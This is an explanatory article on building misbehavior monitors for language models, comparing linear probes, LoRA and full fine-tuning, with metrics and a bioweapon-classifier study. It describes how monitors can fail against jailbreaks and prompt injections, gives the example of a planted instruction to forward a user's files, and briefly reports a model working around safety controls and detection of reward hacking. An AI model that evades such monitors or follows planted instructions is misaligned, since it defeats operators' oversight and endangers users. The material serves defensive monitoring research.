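# How much to retrain a misbehavior monitor, and what retraining costs in robustness

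## What a monitor is and how much of a model it can retrain

A misbehavior monitor is a classifier that scores each of a language model's exchanges for signs of trouble. An exchange includes the user's request, any accompanying documents and tool outputs, and the model's reply. When the score exceeds a threshold, the operator's system acts, for instance by blocking the reply or sending the exchange to a human reviewer. Developers usually build the monitor from a language model, and they can retrain anywhere from none to all of that model's weights (the numbers adjusted in training, also called parameters). More retraining gives the monitor more freedom to fit its training examples, but experiments do not all agree on whether it also makes the monitor better on unfamiliar data or against people trying to evade it.

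### What monitors look for

Harmful requests from users are the most familiar target. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), from Claude developer Anthropic, describes how the company handles them in biology. When a user asks the Fable 5 model for a restricted biological task, or the model produces something harmful, small classifiers fire and the system passes the request to Opus 5, a model that is less capable in biology. Harmful requests are hard to separate from legitimate ones because legitimate work can look alarming. For example, scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. At launch, Anthropic blocked almost all biology; in August 2026 it retrained the classifier and cut biology-related rerouting by about 85%. Such a monitor can err by firing on harmless content (a false positive) or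 by missing harmful content (a false negative). It must also withstand jailbreaks, which are prompts that attackers write to get a forbidden request through.

A deception monitor looks for misbehavior by the model itself. A model may report work it never did, or it may earn a high score on a test by exploiting the way the test is scored, which researchers call reward hacking. A deceptive reply may look innocent, which is one reason to look for evidence inside the model. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from Goodfire, a company that sells tools for inspecting models, reports an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, and probes that detect it.

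In a prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in text that an assistant reads, such as an email or a web page. The instructions might tell the assistant to forward the user's files to an outside address. An assistant that reads such text will eventually encounter an injection, and it may follow the planted instructions because the model receives them in the same stream as the user's request. This can happen without the user or the model being at fault. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) describes monitors that catch prompt injections, jailbreaks and unsafe requests before the assistant acts on them.

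### Activations and probes

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector of numbers for each token, and these vectors are called activations. In a mid-sized model, each vector might hold 4,096 numbers. Later layers build on the vectors from earlier ones, and the last layer's vectors determine which token comes next.

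A linear probe turns one of these vectors into a probability:

p = σ(w·h + b)

Here h is the activation vector, w is a vector of the same length, b is a single number, and σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which maps any number to between 0 and 1. Training chooses w and b so that p is high on bad examples and low on good ones. The model that produces h stays fixed, so for vectors of length 4,096 only 4,097 numbers are trained. The vector w defines one direction in the space of activations, and the score depends only on how far h lies along it. A linear probe can therefore use a distinction only if the model already computes it and represents it roughly along a line.

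Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, proposed linear probes as a way to inspect image classifiers. They compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network and made sure that measuring never influenced the model. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes how later researchers turned this diagnostic tool into a safety monitor.

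The formula gives one score per token, but an operator usually wants one per exchange. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, tried averaging the activations over the whole text, but a short dangerous passage in a long harmless text barely changes the average. Their alternative keeps a running average of token scores, in which the newest score counts for half, and uses its highest value. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, also tried an "attention probe", which learns how much weight to give each token. Because probes can combine tokens in different ways, two probes on the same fixed model can perform quite differently.

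### From a small update to full retraining

Most of a model's weights sit in large matrices. A single matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 holds 16,777,216 of them, and full fine-tuning may change every one. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a much smaller change, low-rank adaptation. They keep the original matrix W fixed and add the product of two thin matrices, so that the layer computes with

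W + BA

where B has 4,096 rows and r columns, and A has r rows and 4,096 columns. The number r is the rank. At rank 16, B and A together hold 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072 weights, which is 128 times fewer than W. Training starts with B at zero, so the model begins exactly as it was. The low rank also limits what the update can do: it responds to at most 16 directions in the layer's input, and it moves the output along at most 16 directions.

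A LoRA probe combines a linear probe with LoRA. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi et al., 2025) places a linear probe near the top of a model and trains it jointly with LoRA updates in all the layers below. The formula is still σ(w·h + b), but training can now also change h to make it easier to classify.

Partial fine-tuning keeps the lower layers fixed and fully retrains the last few. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues retrained only the last layer, then the last two, four and eight, and so on up to half of the model.

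Full fine-tuning trains the whole network. McKenzie and colleagues first replace the output layer, which turns activations into next-token predictions, with a linear classification head. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues keep the output layer and train the model to complete a question about the text with "harmful" or "not". The version with a classification head still applies a linear function to an activation vector, as a probe does, but the two methods differ in how much training can change that vector.

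Some monitors need no training. A prompted monitor is a language model asked to classify an exchange. McKenzie and colleagues give the model two possible continuations, one calling the exchange high-stakes and the other low-stakes, and compare the probabilities the model assigns to them.

A worked model shows how far apart these options lie. Suppose it has 32 layers, each with four attention matrices of 4,096 by 4,096 and two feedforward matrices that are four times as wide, the proportions that Hu and colleagues assume. Leaving aside the vocabulary tables and other small parts, the counts are:

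| Method | Weights trained | Layers that change |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted monitor | 0 | none |
| Linear probe on one layer | 4,097 | none |
| LoRA at rank 16 on every matrix | 37.7 million | all 32 |
| Last layer retrained in full | 201 million | 1 |
| Full fine-tuning | 6.4 billion | all 32 |

LoRA trains less than a fifth as many weights here as retraining a single layer does, but it changes layers from the bottom of the model to the top. The number of trained weights can therefore be a misleading measure of how much of the model has changed, and the degree of adaptation doesn't quite fall on a single scale.

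### Three questions that experiments mix

Monitors can differ in three separate ways: how many weights the developer trains, how large the underlying model is, and whether the monitor shares the monitored model's computation. Published comparisons often change all three together. McKenzie and colleagues, for example, compare probes on the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.3-70B with fully fine-tuned monitors that include Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B. This comparison is sensible for an operator who already serves the 70-billion-parameter model and therefore already computes its activations. But it cannot isolate the effect of retraining, because the probe benefits from a far larger model's representations. If the probe does well, the reason might be the model's size or the decision to leave the model unchanged.

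Even at a fixed model size, the learning rate (the size of the steps that training takes) can determine whether full fine-tuning beats LoRA. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods on the same prompt-safety data. They used two matched 400-million-parameter models, an encoder (which reads a whole text at once) and a decoder (which reads from left to right). With conventional learning rates, full fine-tuning led by 2 to 3 percentage points on both models. When they used the same search to choose each method's learning rate on the encoder, the two methods were equivalent within a margin set in advance. They did not repeat that search on the decoder.

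The training target also mattered. Training the LoRA model to write a one-sentence reason after its verdict raised its accuracy by 4.0 points, while training it to write an equally long sentence with no content gave no improvement. The experiment used small models and a single training set of about 29,000 prompts, so the exact effect sizes may not carry over to other setups. But it shows that a gap of a few points between LoRA and full fine-tuning can come from the training recipe, and many published gaps are no bigger. Alderete and colleagues also found that earlier comparisons of LoRA-trained safety classifiers with fully fine-tuned ones had used different base models and different data.

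### What it means to share computation

A probe on the monitored model adds very little computation, because the model has to compute its activations anyway. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) calculates that a probe reading all 46 layers of a model with vectors of length 4,096 needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations, some 21,000 times as many.

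LoRA updates can also run during generation if the operator installs them in the served model, so that the monitor reads the adapted activations as the model produces text. But those activations also determine the text, so installing the updates changes the model's answers. According to Obeso and colleagues, a linear probe preserves the model's behavior exactly, while LoRA trained without restraint gives the best detection but may change the outputs considerably. They add a penalty during training that keeps the adapted model close to the original.

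The alternative is to serve the original model and run the adapted version alongside it. The adapted version takes little extra storage. For the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, Hu and colleagues reduced the file for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Running it is more of a burden. As a language model reads, it stores two vectors per token at each layer, called keys and values, so that it need not process the earlier text again for every new token. *Activated LoRA* (Greenewald, Lastras and colleagues, 2025) explains that an ordinary LoRA monitor cannot reuse these stored vectors, known as the KV cache. The LoRA update changes the matrices that produce keys and values, so the stored vectors no longer match, and the adapted model must read the entire conversation again through all its layers. The widely used serving program vLLM therefore includes an adapter's identity in the label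 of each cached block to keep the adapter's cache separate from the base model's, as *Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model KV-Cache Reuse with Activated LoRA* (2025) describes.

A monitor can share some computation with the served model without changing it. If only the monitor's top layers are retrained, it can reuse the served model's lower layers, so that only the retrained layers run twice. Greenewald and colleagues switch their LoRA update on only after the conversation ends, at a short instruction that calls the monitor. Everything before that point keeps its original keys and values, and in their timings the monitor ran up to 35 times faster than with ordinary LoRA. However, the update can no longer change how the model encodes the conversation, and it sometimes needs a higher rank to perform well.

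A prompted monitor can also use the cache. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) have Claude assess each conversation right after its reply by adding a short instruction to the text it has already processed. On Fable 5, this flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier flagged, at a 1% false-positive rate. The 78% measures agreement with another classifier, and both could miss the same misuse.

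### How to read the numbers

A monitor's threshold sets the balance between missed cases and false alarms. The true-positive rate is the share of bad cases that the monitor catches, and the false-positive rate is the share of good cases that it flags. Neither rate is very informative without the other. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested four wordings of a prompted monitor on injected instructions. With one wording, the monitor caught 11% of them and flagged 1.4% of harmless inputs. With another, it caught 93% and flagged 18.9%. The catch rates alone would make the second wording look eight times better.

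AUROC (the area under the curve that plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate) doesn't require choosing a threshold. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen bad example scores above a randomly chosen good one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Its weakness for monitoring is that it covers every false-positive rate, including ones no operator would accept. The part of the curve below a 1% false-positive rate contributes at most 0.01 to the total, so a monitor that catches no bad examples at those rates could still score almost 0.99.

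Two other measures focus on the low false-positive rates at which operators have to run a monitor. One is the true-positive rate at 1% false positives, which is the share of bad cases the monitor catches when its threshold is set to flag 1% of good ones. The other is log-space AUROC, which Cunningham, Peng and colleagues compute over false-positive rates from 0.1% to 10% on a logarithmic scale, so that the range from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as the range from 1% to 10%. Its values can't be compared with ordinary AUROC values. When it is scaled so that a perfect monitor scores 1, guessing scores about 0.02, compared with 0.5 on ordinary AUROC.

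When researchers test a monitor against attackers, they often report the attack success rate, the share of harmful attempts that get past the monitor. This rate depends heavily on who made the attempts and how hard they tried.

Even a 1% false-positive rate can be far too high, because misbehavior is rare. If 100 of a million exchanges are harmful, a monitor that flags 80% of the harmful ones and 1% of the rest raises 80 true alarms and 9,999 false ones. Fewer than 1% of its alarms are correct. AUROC doesn't reflect this, because it does not depend on how common the harmful cases are.

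The numbers in the example are plausible. The detection rate is close to the one Zhang and colleagues report. As for the base rate, Anthropic reports that its internal monitoring caught the Mythos 5.1 model working around safety controls in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, or fewer than 100 in a million, though that figure excludes anything the monitoring missed. Operators who refuse flagged requests therefore aim for a false-alarm rate well below 1%. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report a system that flagged 0.05% of real traffic, or about 500 exchanges in a million. A higher rate is tolerable in the first stage of a cascade, where a monitor that uses little compute passes suspicious cases to one that uses more, and a false alarm only wastes computation.

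### Robust to what?

A monitor may handle one kind of change well and another badly. The mildest kind is new data. Developers often train on synthetic conversations and then deploy on real ones, which differ in length, topic and style. Such a difference is called distribution shift. David and Fomin test for it across 13 benchmarks by leaving one dataset out of training and scoring the monitor on that dataset. Results from Alderete and colleagues show why this test is necessary. Their trained 400-million-parameter models beat a prompted 8-billion-parameter model on data like the training set, but did worse than it on two of three unfamiliar datasets. The trained models also flagged between 27% and 66% of harmless prompts that look harmful, compared with 2% to 3% for the larger model. Retraining may have damaged features useful on other data, but the prompted model was also twenty times larger,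 so the comparison doesn't establish the cause.

Attackers are a harder test because they choose inputs to defeat the monitor. A fixed set of old jailbreaks only partly captures this. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that the people who wrote their test attacks were targeting other Claude models and did not know about the new detectors. An attacker who can repeatedly try prompts against a particular monitor may find weaknesses that the old attacks missed. They also warn that probes might do worse under direct attack, partly because a probe is built into the model the attacker is manipulating.

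The monitored model can change too, because developers keep retraining it. A probe's w fits the activations of one version. After an update, the same concept may lie along a somewhat different direction, but the formula will still produce plausible-looking scores. A separate classifier that reads only text doesn't depend on the model's activations, although a retrained model may write differently from the text the classifier was trained on. Training a new probe takes little work if the labeled examples still apply, but somebody first has to notice that the old one has stopped working.

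## Why retraining can weaken a classifier on new data

Full fine-tuning can lower a classifier's accuracy on unfamiliar data even while it raises accuracy on data like the training set. The best-known explanation comes from a paper on image classifiers, *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022), which traces the problem to how training starts. A developer attaches a new classification head with random weights to a pretrained model, then trains the head and all the layers below it at the same time. While the head is still wrong, the lower layers change to compensate, but only for the kinds of input in the training data. Activations for other inputs change less, so a head fitted to the changed activations fits them poorly. The paper calls this feature distortion, where "features" are the activations that the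 head takes as input.

### A two-dimensional example

Suppose each input is a pair of numbers (x₁, x₂) and the correct output is 1.8x₁ + 2x₂. Pretraining has produced a single feature, h = 0.9x₁ + x₂, and the head multiplies it by a number v. This feature is ideal because v = 2 gives the correct output for every input. The training data, however, only includes inputs where x₂ is zero.

A linear probe keeps h fixed and fits only v. On the training data, 0.9v must equal 1.8, so v = 2, and the probe is also correct on inputs outside the training data.

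Full fine-tuning can also change the coefficients inside the feature. Suppose the feature is h = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ and the head starts at v = 0. With squared error, the gradient for b₂ is proportional to x₂, which is zero in every training example, so b₂ stays at 1. Both v and b₁ grow until v·b₁ = 1.8. If the training steps are very small, b₁² − v² stays at its starting value of 0.81. Together, these conditions give v = 1.2 and b₁ = 1.5, so the trained model computes 1.8x₁ + 1.2x₂.

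| Method | Head v | Feature h | Output at (1, 0); correct is 1.8 | Output at (0, 1); correct is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 2 | 0.9x₁ + x₂ | 1.8 | 2 |
| Full fine-tuning | 1.2 | 1.5x₁ + x₂ | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Head first, then everything | 2 | 0.9x₁ + x₂ | 1.8 | 2 |

Fine-tuning fit the training data by changing both the head and b₁, which left the head too small for x₂. This error would not show up on held-out examples with x₂ = 0. The last row shows the paper's remedy, which is to train the head alone and then train the whole model from there. Here the head already fits the training data when the second stage begins, so the gradients are zero and the parameters don't change.

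Kumar and colleagues prove a general version for linear features of any dimension. The gradient on the feature weights is a combination of training inputs, so features never change along directions perpendicular to all of those inputs. Their lower bound on fine-tuning's error holds throughout training, so stopping early doesn't avoid it. On familiar data, however, fine-tuning does better than a probe if the pretrained features are slightly wrong, because, unlike a probe, it can correct them. The proofs cover only two-layer linear networks with squared error, so experiments must test whether the effect appears in deep classifiers.

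### The experiments on images

The paper tested ten distribution shifts. In one, the training images of bears showed black bears and sloth bears, and the test images showed brown bears and polar bears. In another, the satellite images came from North America for training and from Africa and Europe for testing. Each comparison started all the methods from the same pretrained model, so model size played no part. The average accuracies were:

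| Method | Familiar data | Unfamiliar data |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probe | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Head first, then everything | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Fine-tuning beat the probe on five of six familiar datasets but lost to it on eight of ten unfamiliar ones. The researchers also gave fine-tuning an unrealistic advantage by choosing its learning rate and stopping point on the unfamiliar test data. When they used the same selection for both methods, the probe still scored higher, at 67.1% compared with 61.3%.

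The evidence for the mechanism is weaker than the evidence for the accuracy gap. On the animal images, fine-tuning moved the features of familiar examples by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of unfamiliar examples by 0.0167. The difference is in the predicted direction but small, whereas in the two-dimensional example the feature doesn't move at all along x₂. Training the head first reduced both distances to about 0.001, as the theory predicts.

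### When the assumptions fail

The argument assumes that the pretrained features are good and that the new data differ greatly from the training data. If the features are poor, fine-tuning can be more accurate than training a probe. In the example, if pretraining had produced h = 0.9x₁ + 3x₂, the probe would output 6 at (0, 1) and the fine-tuned model would output 3.6, which is closer to the correct value of 2.

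Kumar and colleagues found the same reversal in practice. When they used a weaker pretrained model on the animal images, fine-tuning scored higher than the probe on unfamiliar data, 71% to 66%. Fine-tuning also scored higher when the shift was small, with 92.3% against the probe's 82.7% on a test set collected to closely resemble the training set.

*On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025), a study of image models, conflicts with the 2022 result more directly. It found that linear probes had the lowest robustness on unfamiliar data, at 61%, and full fine-tuning the highest, at 73%. The other fine-tuning methods had about the same robustness as one another. Poor features could explain this within the 2022 account, but developers rarely know whether their features are good enough until they have run the tests.

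### The same idea in language models

Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, tested head-first training on RoBERTa-base, a small text encoder, with 13 classification datasets. Head-first training outperformed ordinary fine-tuning on both familiar and unfamiliar data, and it changed the features less. These results support the remedy, and the paper gives a second reason why it works. Training the head alone makes its weights much larger (on one dataset, their overall size rose from 0.95 to 24.8), so a small change in the features is enough to produce a given change in the output. The larger head also makes the probabilities overconfident, which Tomihari and Sato corrected by dividing the head's outputs by a constant. That correction doesn't change how a two-class monitor ranks exchanges, so it matters only to an operator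 who reads the scores as probabilities.

LoRA can still distort features. Tomihari and Sato show that, in the linear setting, early LoRA training closely resembles full fine-tuning, except that the part of the update due to feature changes is multiplied by a constant. On one dataset, LoRA moved the features by 10.6 units when it started from an untrained head and by 4.6 when the head was trained first.

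Most comparisons of LoRA with full fine-tuning measure forgetting, the loss of abilities the model had before training. Forgetting shows whether training has damaged what the model learned in pretraining, but it is only indirect evidence about monitors, because a model could get worse at general questions and still recognize a new kind of harmful request.

In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), a model fully fine-tuned on code scored 0.414 on general tasks unrelated to code, while a rank-64 LoRA model scored 0.509. After training on mathematics, the scores were nearly equal, at 0.559 for full fine-tuning and 0.567 for rank-256 LoRA. LoRA may forget less simply because it learns less. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues tested this explanation in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) on RoBERTa-base classifiers that had reached equal accuracy on their tasks, and LoRA still forgot less.

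However, they also found that LoRA caused more forgetting than full fine-tuning at high learning rates. They traced much of LoRA's forgetting to "intruder dimensions", which are strong new directions in the weight matrices that don't resemble any of the pretrained ones. In one classifier, shrinking the strongest intruder dimension in each matrix to 70% of its size removed a third of the forgetting without changing accuracy. Full fine-tuning almost never produced intruder dimensions, but it usually caused more forgetting than LoRA. So neither the number of trained weights nor the presence of intruder dimensions reliably predicts how much a model will forget.

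Newer results are just as mixed:

- *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025) found about equal forgetting with the two methods. It suggests that translation required little change because the models could already translate.
- *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare* (2026) found that LoRA did worse on both counts. With its larger training set, LoRA lost 6.0 points on five unrelated benchmarks and full fine-tuning lost 4.7, and LoRA also learned less of the medical material.
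- *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained the text encoder BERT on a series of tasks. Average forgetting was 19.9% with full fine-tuning and 0.6% with LoRA, but full fine-tuning finished with higher average accuracy, 64.5% against 59.5%.

The BERT result also conflicts with a sequential experiment by Shuttleworth and colleagues, in which LoRA forgot more. They merged each LoRA update into the model before starting the next task, so the intruder dimensions accumulated. For a developer who keeps updating one monitor as new attacks appear, training a fresh adapter on the original model may be safer than merging one adapter after another.

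These studies partly support the 2022 account. Smaller updates often preserve more of the pretrained model, but the learning rate, the task and the order of training can each reverse the result.

### Does full fine-tuning win on familiar data?

Full fine-tuning may not beat LoRA even on familiar data, where more retraining is expected to help. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) compared the methods on 18 models and 17 tasks. Average accuracy was 0.620 before training, 0.718 after full fine-tuning and 0.745 after rank-8 LoRA. Like LoRA, full fine-tuning moved the internal representations of all inputs in nearly the same direction. If that also held for inputs far from the training data, it would be evidence against the selective change that Kumar and colleagues describe.

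*LoRA Without Regret*, by Thinking Machines, an AI company that sells model training, gives a reason to expect LoRA and full fine-tuning to perform equally well. LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium datasets when the researchers applied it to all layers and tuned its learning rate, which had to be about ten times higher than for full fine-tuning. It fell behind when the dataset exceeded the LoRA update's capacity. Monitors should rarely reach that limit, since a yes-or-no label carries at most one bit of information. The labels in Alderete and colleagues' training set carry at most 29,095 bits, and their LoRA update has 8.1 million weights.

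LoRA didn't solve the small classifiers' problems with unfamiliar data in that study. With either training method, they scored 8 to 23 points below the larger prompted model on adversarial jailbreaks. Their false alarms on harmless prompts may come partly from the training data, where repeated examples had raised the share of unsafe prompts to 59%.

Leaving the model unchanged doesn't guarantee good results either. *False Sense of Security* (2025) trained probes and other small classifiers on fixed activations to detect malicious inputs. Their accuracy was 99% on familiar data but fell to between 23% and 30% on "cleaned" versions of the datasets. The paper attributes the drop to superficial patterns in the training data. The two-dimensional example doesn't show this danger because it has only one feature. Training a real probe means selecting among thousands of directions, and if harmful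 requests in the training set share a writing style, the probe may learn to detect that style instead of the harm.

### Transfer to new classification tasks

Retraining can also improve a classifier on tasks that were not in its training data. In *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, Martin and Roger (2026) used LoRA to train Qwen3 models to answer a classification question with a single token, "1" or "0". One training set contained conversations in which users sought help with cyberattacks. Martin and Roger then tested the model on different data with a different question, whether an AI agent had taken a dangerous action that nobody had requested. Training on the cyberattack data alone achieved 75% of the improvement that came from training on agent transcripts. Adding cyberattack data to a small set of agent transcripts still helped when the cyberattack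 examples outnumbered the transcripts 14 to 1.

The trained model failed to transfer to new questions about nearly the same data. Before training on harmful requests, it correctly answered the question "is the user French?" Afterward, it answered "yes" when the conversation contained the kind of harm it had been trained to flag. A model trained to flag only cyberattacks also began to flag chemical harms and misinformation. Further training on general instructions largely fixed both problems but slightly reduced accuracy on the original task.

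These results show that retraining doesn't always hurt performance on unfamiliar data. They don't contradict the 2022 theory, because the comparison was only with a prompted model that hadn't been retrained, not with a probe or a fully fine-tuned model. The setup also lacked the random head that causes the problem in the theory. The model answered through its pretrained output layer, which already gave "1" and "0" a meaning.

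### The prediction for monitors

If the 2022 account holds for monitors, more adaptation should improve detection on data like the training set and weaken it on unfamiliar data. A probe should therefore perform worse than a fully fine-tuned monitor on held-out synthetic conversations, but better on real traffic or new kinds of attack. This prediction is best supported when probes are compared with full fine-tuning that starts from a random head. LoRA has no fixed position between the two in the evidence. Experiments that retrain progressively more layers of a Claude model, or compare probes with LoRA-trained lie detectors, can test the prediction on misbehavior itself. The probe's advantage on unfamiliar data should shrink or reverse if the model represents the misbehavior poorly, if the new data are close to the old, or if the developer trains the head before fine-tuning the rest of the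 model.

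## Bioweapon requests: every degree of retraining on one Claude model

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues compared nearly every degree of adaptation on one large model from the Claude 3 Sonnet family, using requests for help with biological weapons. They trained linear probes on the unchanged model, retrained its last 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers, and fine-tuned it in full. As baselines, they fully fine-tuned four smaller models from the same family. The smaller models, called L, M, S and XS, take roughly 25%, 9%, 2% and 0.6% as much computation to run as the large one, called XL.

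*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) showed that separately trained classifiers could stop most jailbreaks. But guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet with classifiers built from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku increased the computation needed to run the system by about 24%. To save computation, the follow-up study used monitors that read only the user's prompt, not the reply. A prompt monitor sees the same text as the monitored model, so the two can share computation, and prompts contain most of the tokens. In 1,000 Claude.ai exchanges that Sharma and colleagues sampled, the average input was 19,323 tokens long and the average output was 607.

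### The training and test prompts

Claude 3.5 models wrote about 70,000 training prompts, using a written list of permitted and restricted topics. Half were requests for information about building bioweapons, and half were harmless. Automatic transformations then put prompts into jailbreak templates, ciphers or other languages. The fine-tuned models made one pass through this data.

The harmful test prompts came from two sources. About 4,000 were dangerous biology questions from a fixed set, disguised with transformations, some used in training and some new. Another 2,500 came from people Anthropic had invited to attack the classifiers of Sharma and colleagues. The researchers kept inputs if the classifier that screened replies had judged the reply harmful. The harmless test prompts included OR-Bench, which has many requests that only look harmful, so false-positive rates were probably higher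 than they would be in ordinary use.

The researchers mainly measured log-space AUROC between false-positive rates of 0.1% and 10%, because the true-positive rate at a single false-positive rate was too noisy. The score pools all the harmful prompts, so it cannot show whether a monitor handled disguised questions well but human attacks badly.

This design holds the underlying model and the training data constant across degrees of retraining, but two differences remain. The probes were fitted by logistic regression, while the other monitors learned to complete a sentence. The smaller baselines also started from "base" models, which had only been pretrained, whereas the partly retrained monitors started from a version of XL already trained as an assistant. Sharma and colleagues found that base models made better classifiers in tests with Claude 3.5 Haiku, and suggested that assistant training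 leaves a general idea of harm that conflicts with the narrower one a classifier needs. If base models also do better here, the comparison slightly favors the small baselines.

### Three probes on an unchanged model

The mean probe averages the activations of all T tokens in a prompt at one layer, then applies the usual formula to the result:

h̄ = (h₁ + h₂ + … + h_T)/T

score = σ(w·h̄ + b)

Training needs only one vector per prompt, and every token contributes to it. But in a long prompt each token contributes very little. Suppose that b is zero, and that w·h is −4 at each harmless token and +6 at each dangerous one. A prompt of 20 dangerous tokens scores σ(6), or 0.998. If an attacker places the same 20 tokens among 19,980 harmless ones, the average of w·h is

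(20 × 6 − 19,980 × 4)/20,000 = −3.99

and the score is 0.0182. An entirely harmless prompt scores 0.0180, so no usable threshold would separate the two.

The moving-average probe applies the same trained w to each token and takes the peak of a running average:

s_t = σ(w·h_t)

m_t = 0.5 s_t + 0.5 m_(t−1), starting from m₀ = 0

score = the largest m_t

In the example, the running average stays at 0.018 until the dangerous passage begins. It rises to 0.51 after one dangerous token, 0.75 after two and 0.97 after five, however long the prompt is. The factor of 0.5 worked best in preliminary experiments.

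Taking a maximum can cause false alarms, because a long harmless prompt contains thousands of places where the average could spike. Two stray tokens in a row with w·h at +6 would produce a score of 0.75. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes how Google later ran into both this problem and the mean probe's problem on very long prompts to its Gemini models. The probe also learns w from averages but is applied to single tokens, which vary much more. The researchers therefore penalized large weights 100 times as strongly as they did for the suffix probe.

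The suffix probe reads the activations at a single token, so it doesn't need to combine token scores. The operator appends a question about whether the preceding conversation contains information that enables biological harm, along with a warning that such content may be hidden in fiction or behind code words and an instruction to show restraint with innocent requests. The added text stops just before the verdict, and the probe reads its last token. By then the model has processed the question and the whole prompt, so its attention layers have gathered the relevant information into one vector. The disadvantage is that the large model must process the extra text each time.

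### Retraining from the top down

Retraining only the final layers lets a classifier share most of its computation with the monitored model. Earlier researchers used the same arrangement to save memory. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) describes how the developers of the dialogue agent Sparrow trained only the top layers of several models and joined them to a shared set of pretrained layers, which let them run five models at once.

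In this kind of monitor, the original top layers generate the reply and retrained copies of those layers classify the prompt, so the operator can update the classifier without changing the model that users interact with. Early experiments had suggested that retraining a few layers might be enough, since linear probes performed well all the way up to the final layer.

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained these monitors to complete the same suffix with "harmful" or "not". They set the learning rate in inverse proportion to the number of retrained layers, a rule they drew from experiments on smaller datasets. A monitor with the last 10% of its layers retrained therefore used ten times the rate used to retrain the full model. The best rate depended strongly on the number of retrained layers, but less so with small batches, so they used batches of 32 prompts.

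### One layer was almost enough

The table orders the monitors roughly from best to worst. Anthropic keeps XL's architecture confidential, so the costs marked with an asterisk are illustrative values the researchers chose, not measurements. The other costs are approximate.

| Monitor | Computation, as % of XL | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| XL, fully fine-tuned | 100 | best |
| XL, last layer retrained | 4.25* | close to the best |
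| L, fully fine-tuned | 25 | about equal to XL with one retrained layer |
| M, fully fine-tuned | 9 | above the better probes |
| Suffix probe on XL | 3 | between M and S |
| Moving-average probe on XL | 0.1* | between M and S |
| S, fully fine-tuned | 2 | below the better probes |
| XS, fully fine-tuned | 0.6 | above the mean probe |
| Mean probe on XL | 0.1* | worst |

Retraining one layer of XL was enough to match L, a separate classifier that takes about a quarter of XL's computation. One layer of a large model clearly needs far less computation than a separate model of L's size, so the result doesn't depend on the exact illustrative figure for computation. Retraining 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers gave no clear further gain, since any differences among the partly retrained monitors were within the variation between runs. All of them stayed slightly below full fine-tuning. With only three training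 runs per setting, each using a different data order, the experiment could have missed a small benefit from deeper retraining. It could also have missed a benefit that required a learning rate other than the one the rule gave.

The largest gain therefore came from replacing the suffix probe with a single retrained layer. Both read the same suffix, and neither changes the layers below. But the suffix probe can only take a weighted sum of one vector's entries, while a retrained layer can attend to the whole prompt and combine information from it nonlinearly. The retrained layer also has far more weights (201 million in the worked example from the first section, against 4,097 for a probe). If we think of it as a very large nonlinear probe, the result suggests that XL's unchanged activations already contained nearly all the information the task required, but that a linear probe at a single layer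 could not extract all of it.

A better probe might have closed some of the gap. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) compared a probe that reads one token at one layer with a probe that reads every token at every layer. When the task was to tell true statements from false ones on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the simpler probe was better with few labels and the larger one was better with more than about 9,100 labels. The bioweapon study had about 70,000 labels but tested only single-layer probes, so its results do not set a limit on what a monitor can do with an unchanged model.

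The fully fine-tuned XL came first even though the test prompts differed from the training prompts, which conflicts with the prediction that a probe should beat full fine-tuning on unfamiliar data. One likely reason is that the monitor, like Martin and Roger's, used the pretrained output layer to classify, so it had no randomly initialized head to start the distortion that Kumar and colleagues describe.

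Sharma and colleagues had tested that choice on their own classifiers and found that completing a sentence worked better than training a new head for classifying both prompts and replies, with a larger advantage for prompts. They suggested that a new head may overfit and makes less use of what the model learned in pretraining. Their result is consistent with the distortion account but doesn't confirm it, because they did not measure whether the features had changed.

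### Worse validation loss, equal test performance

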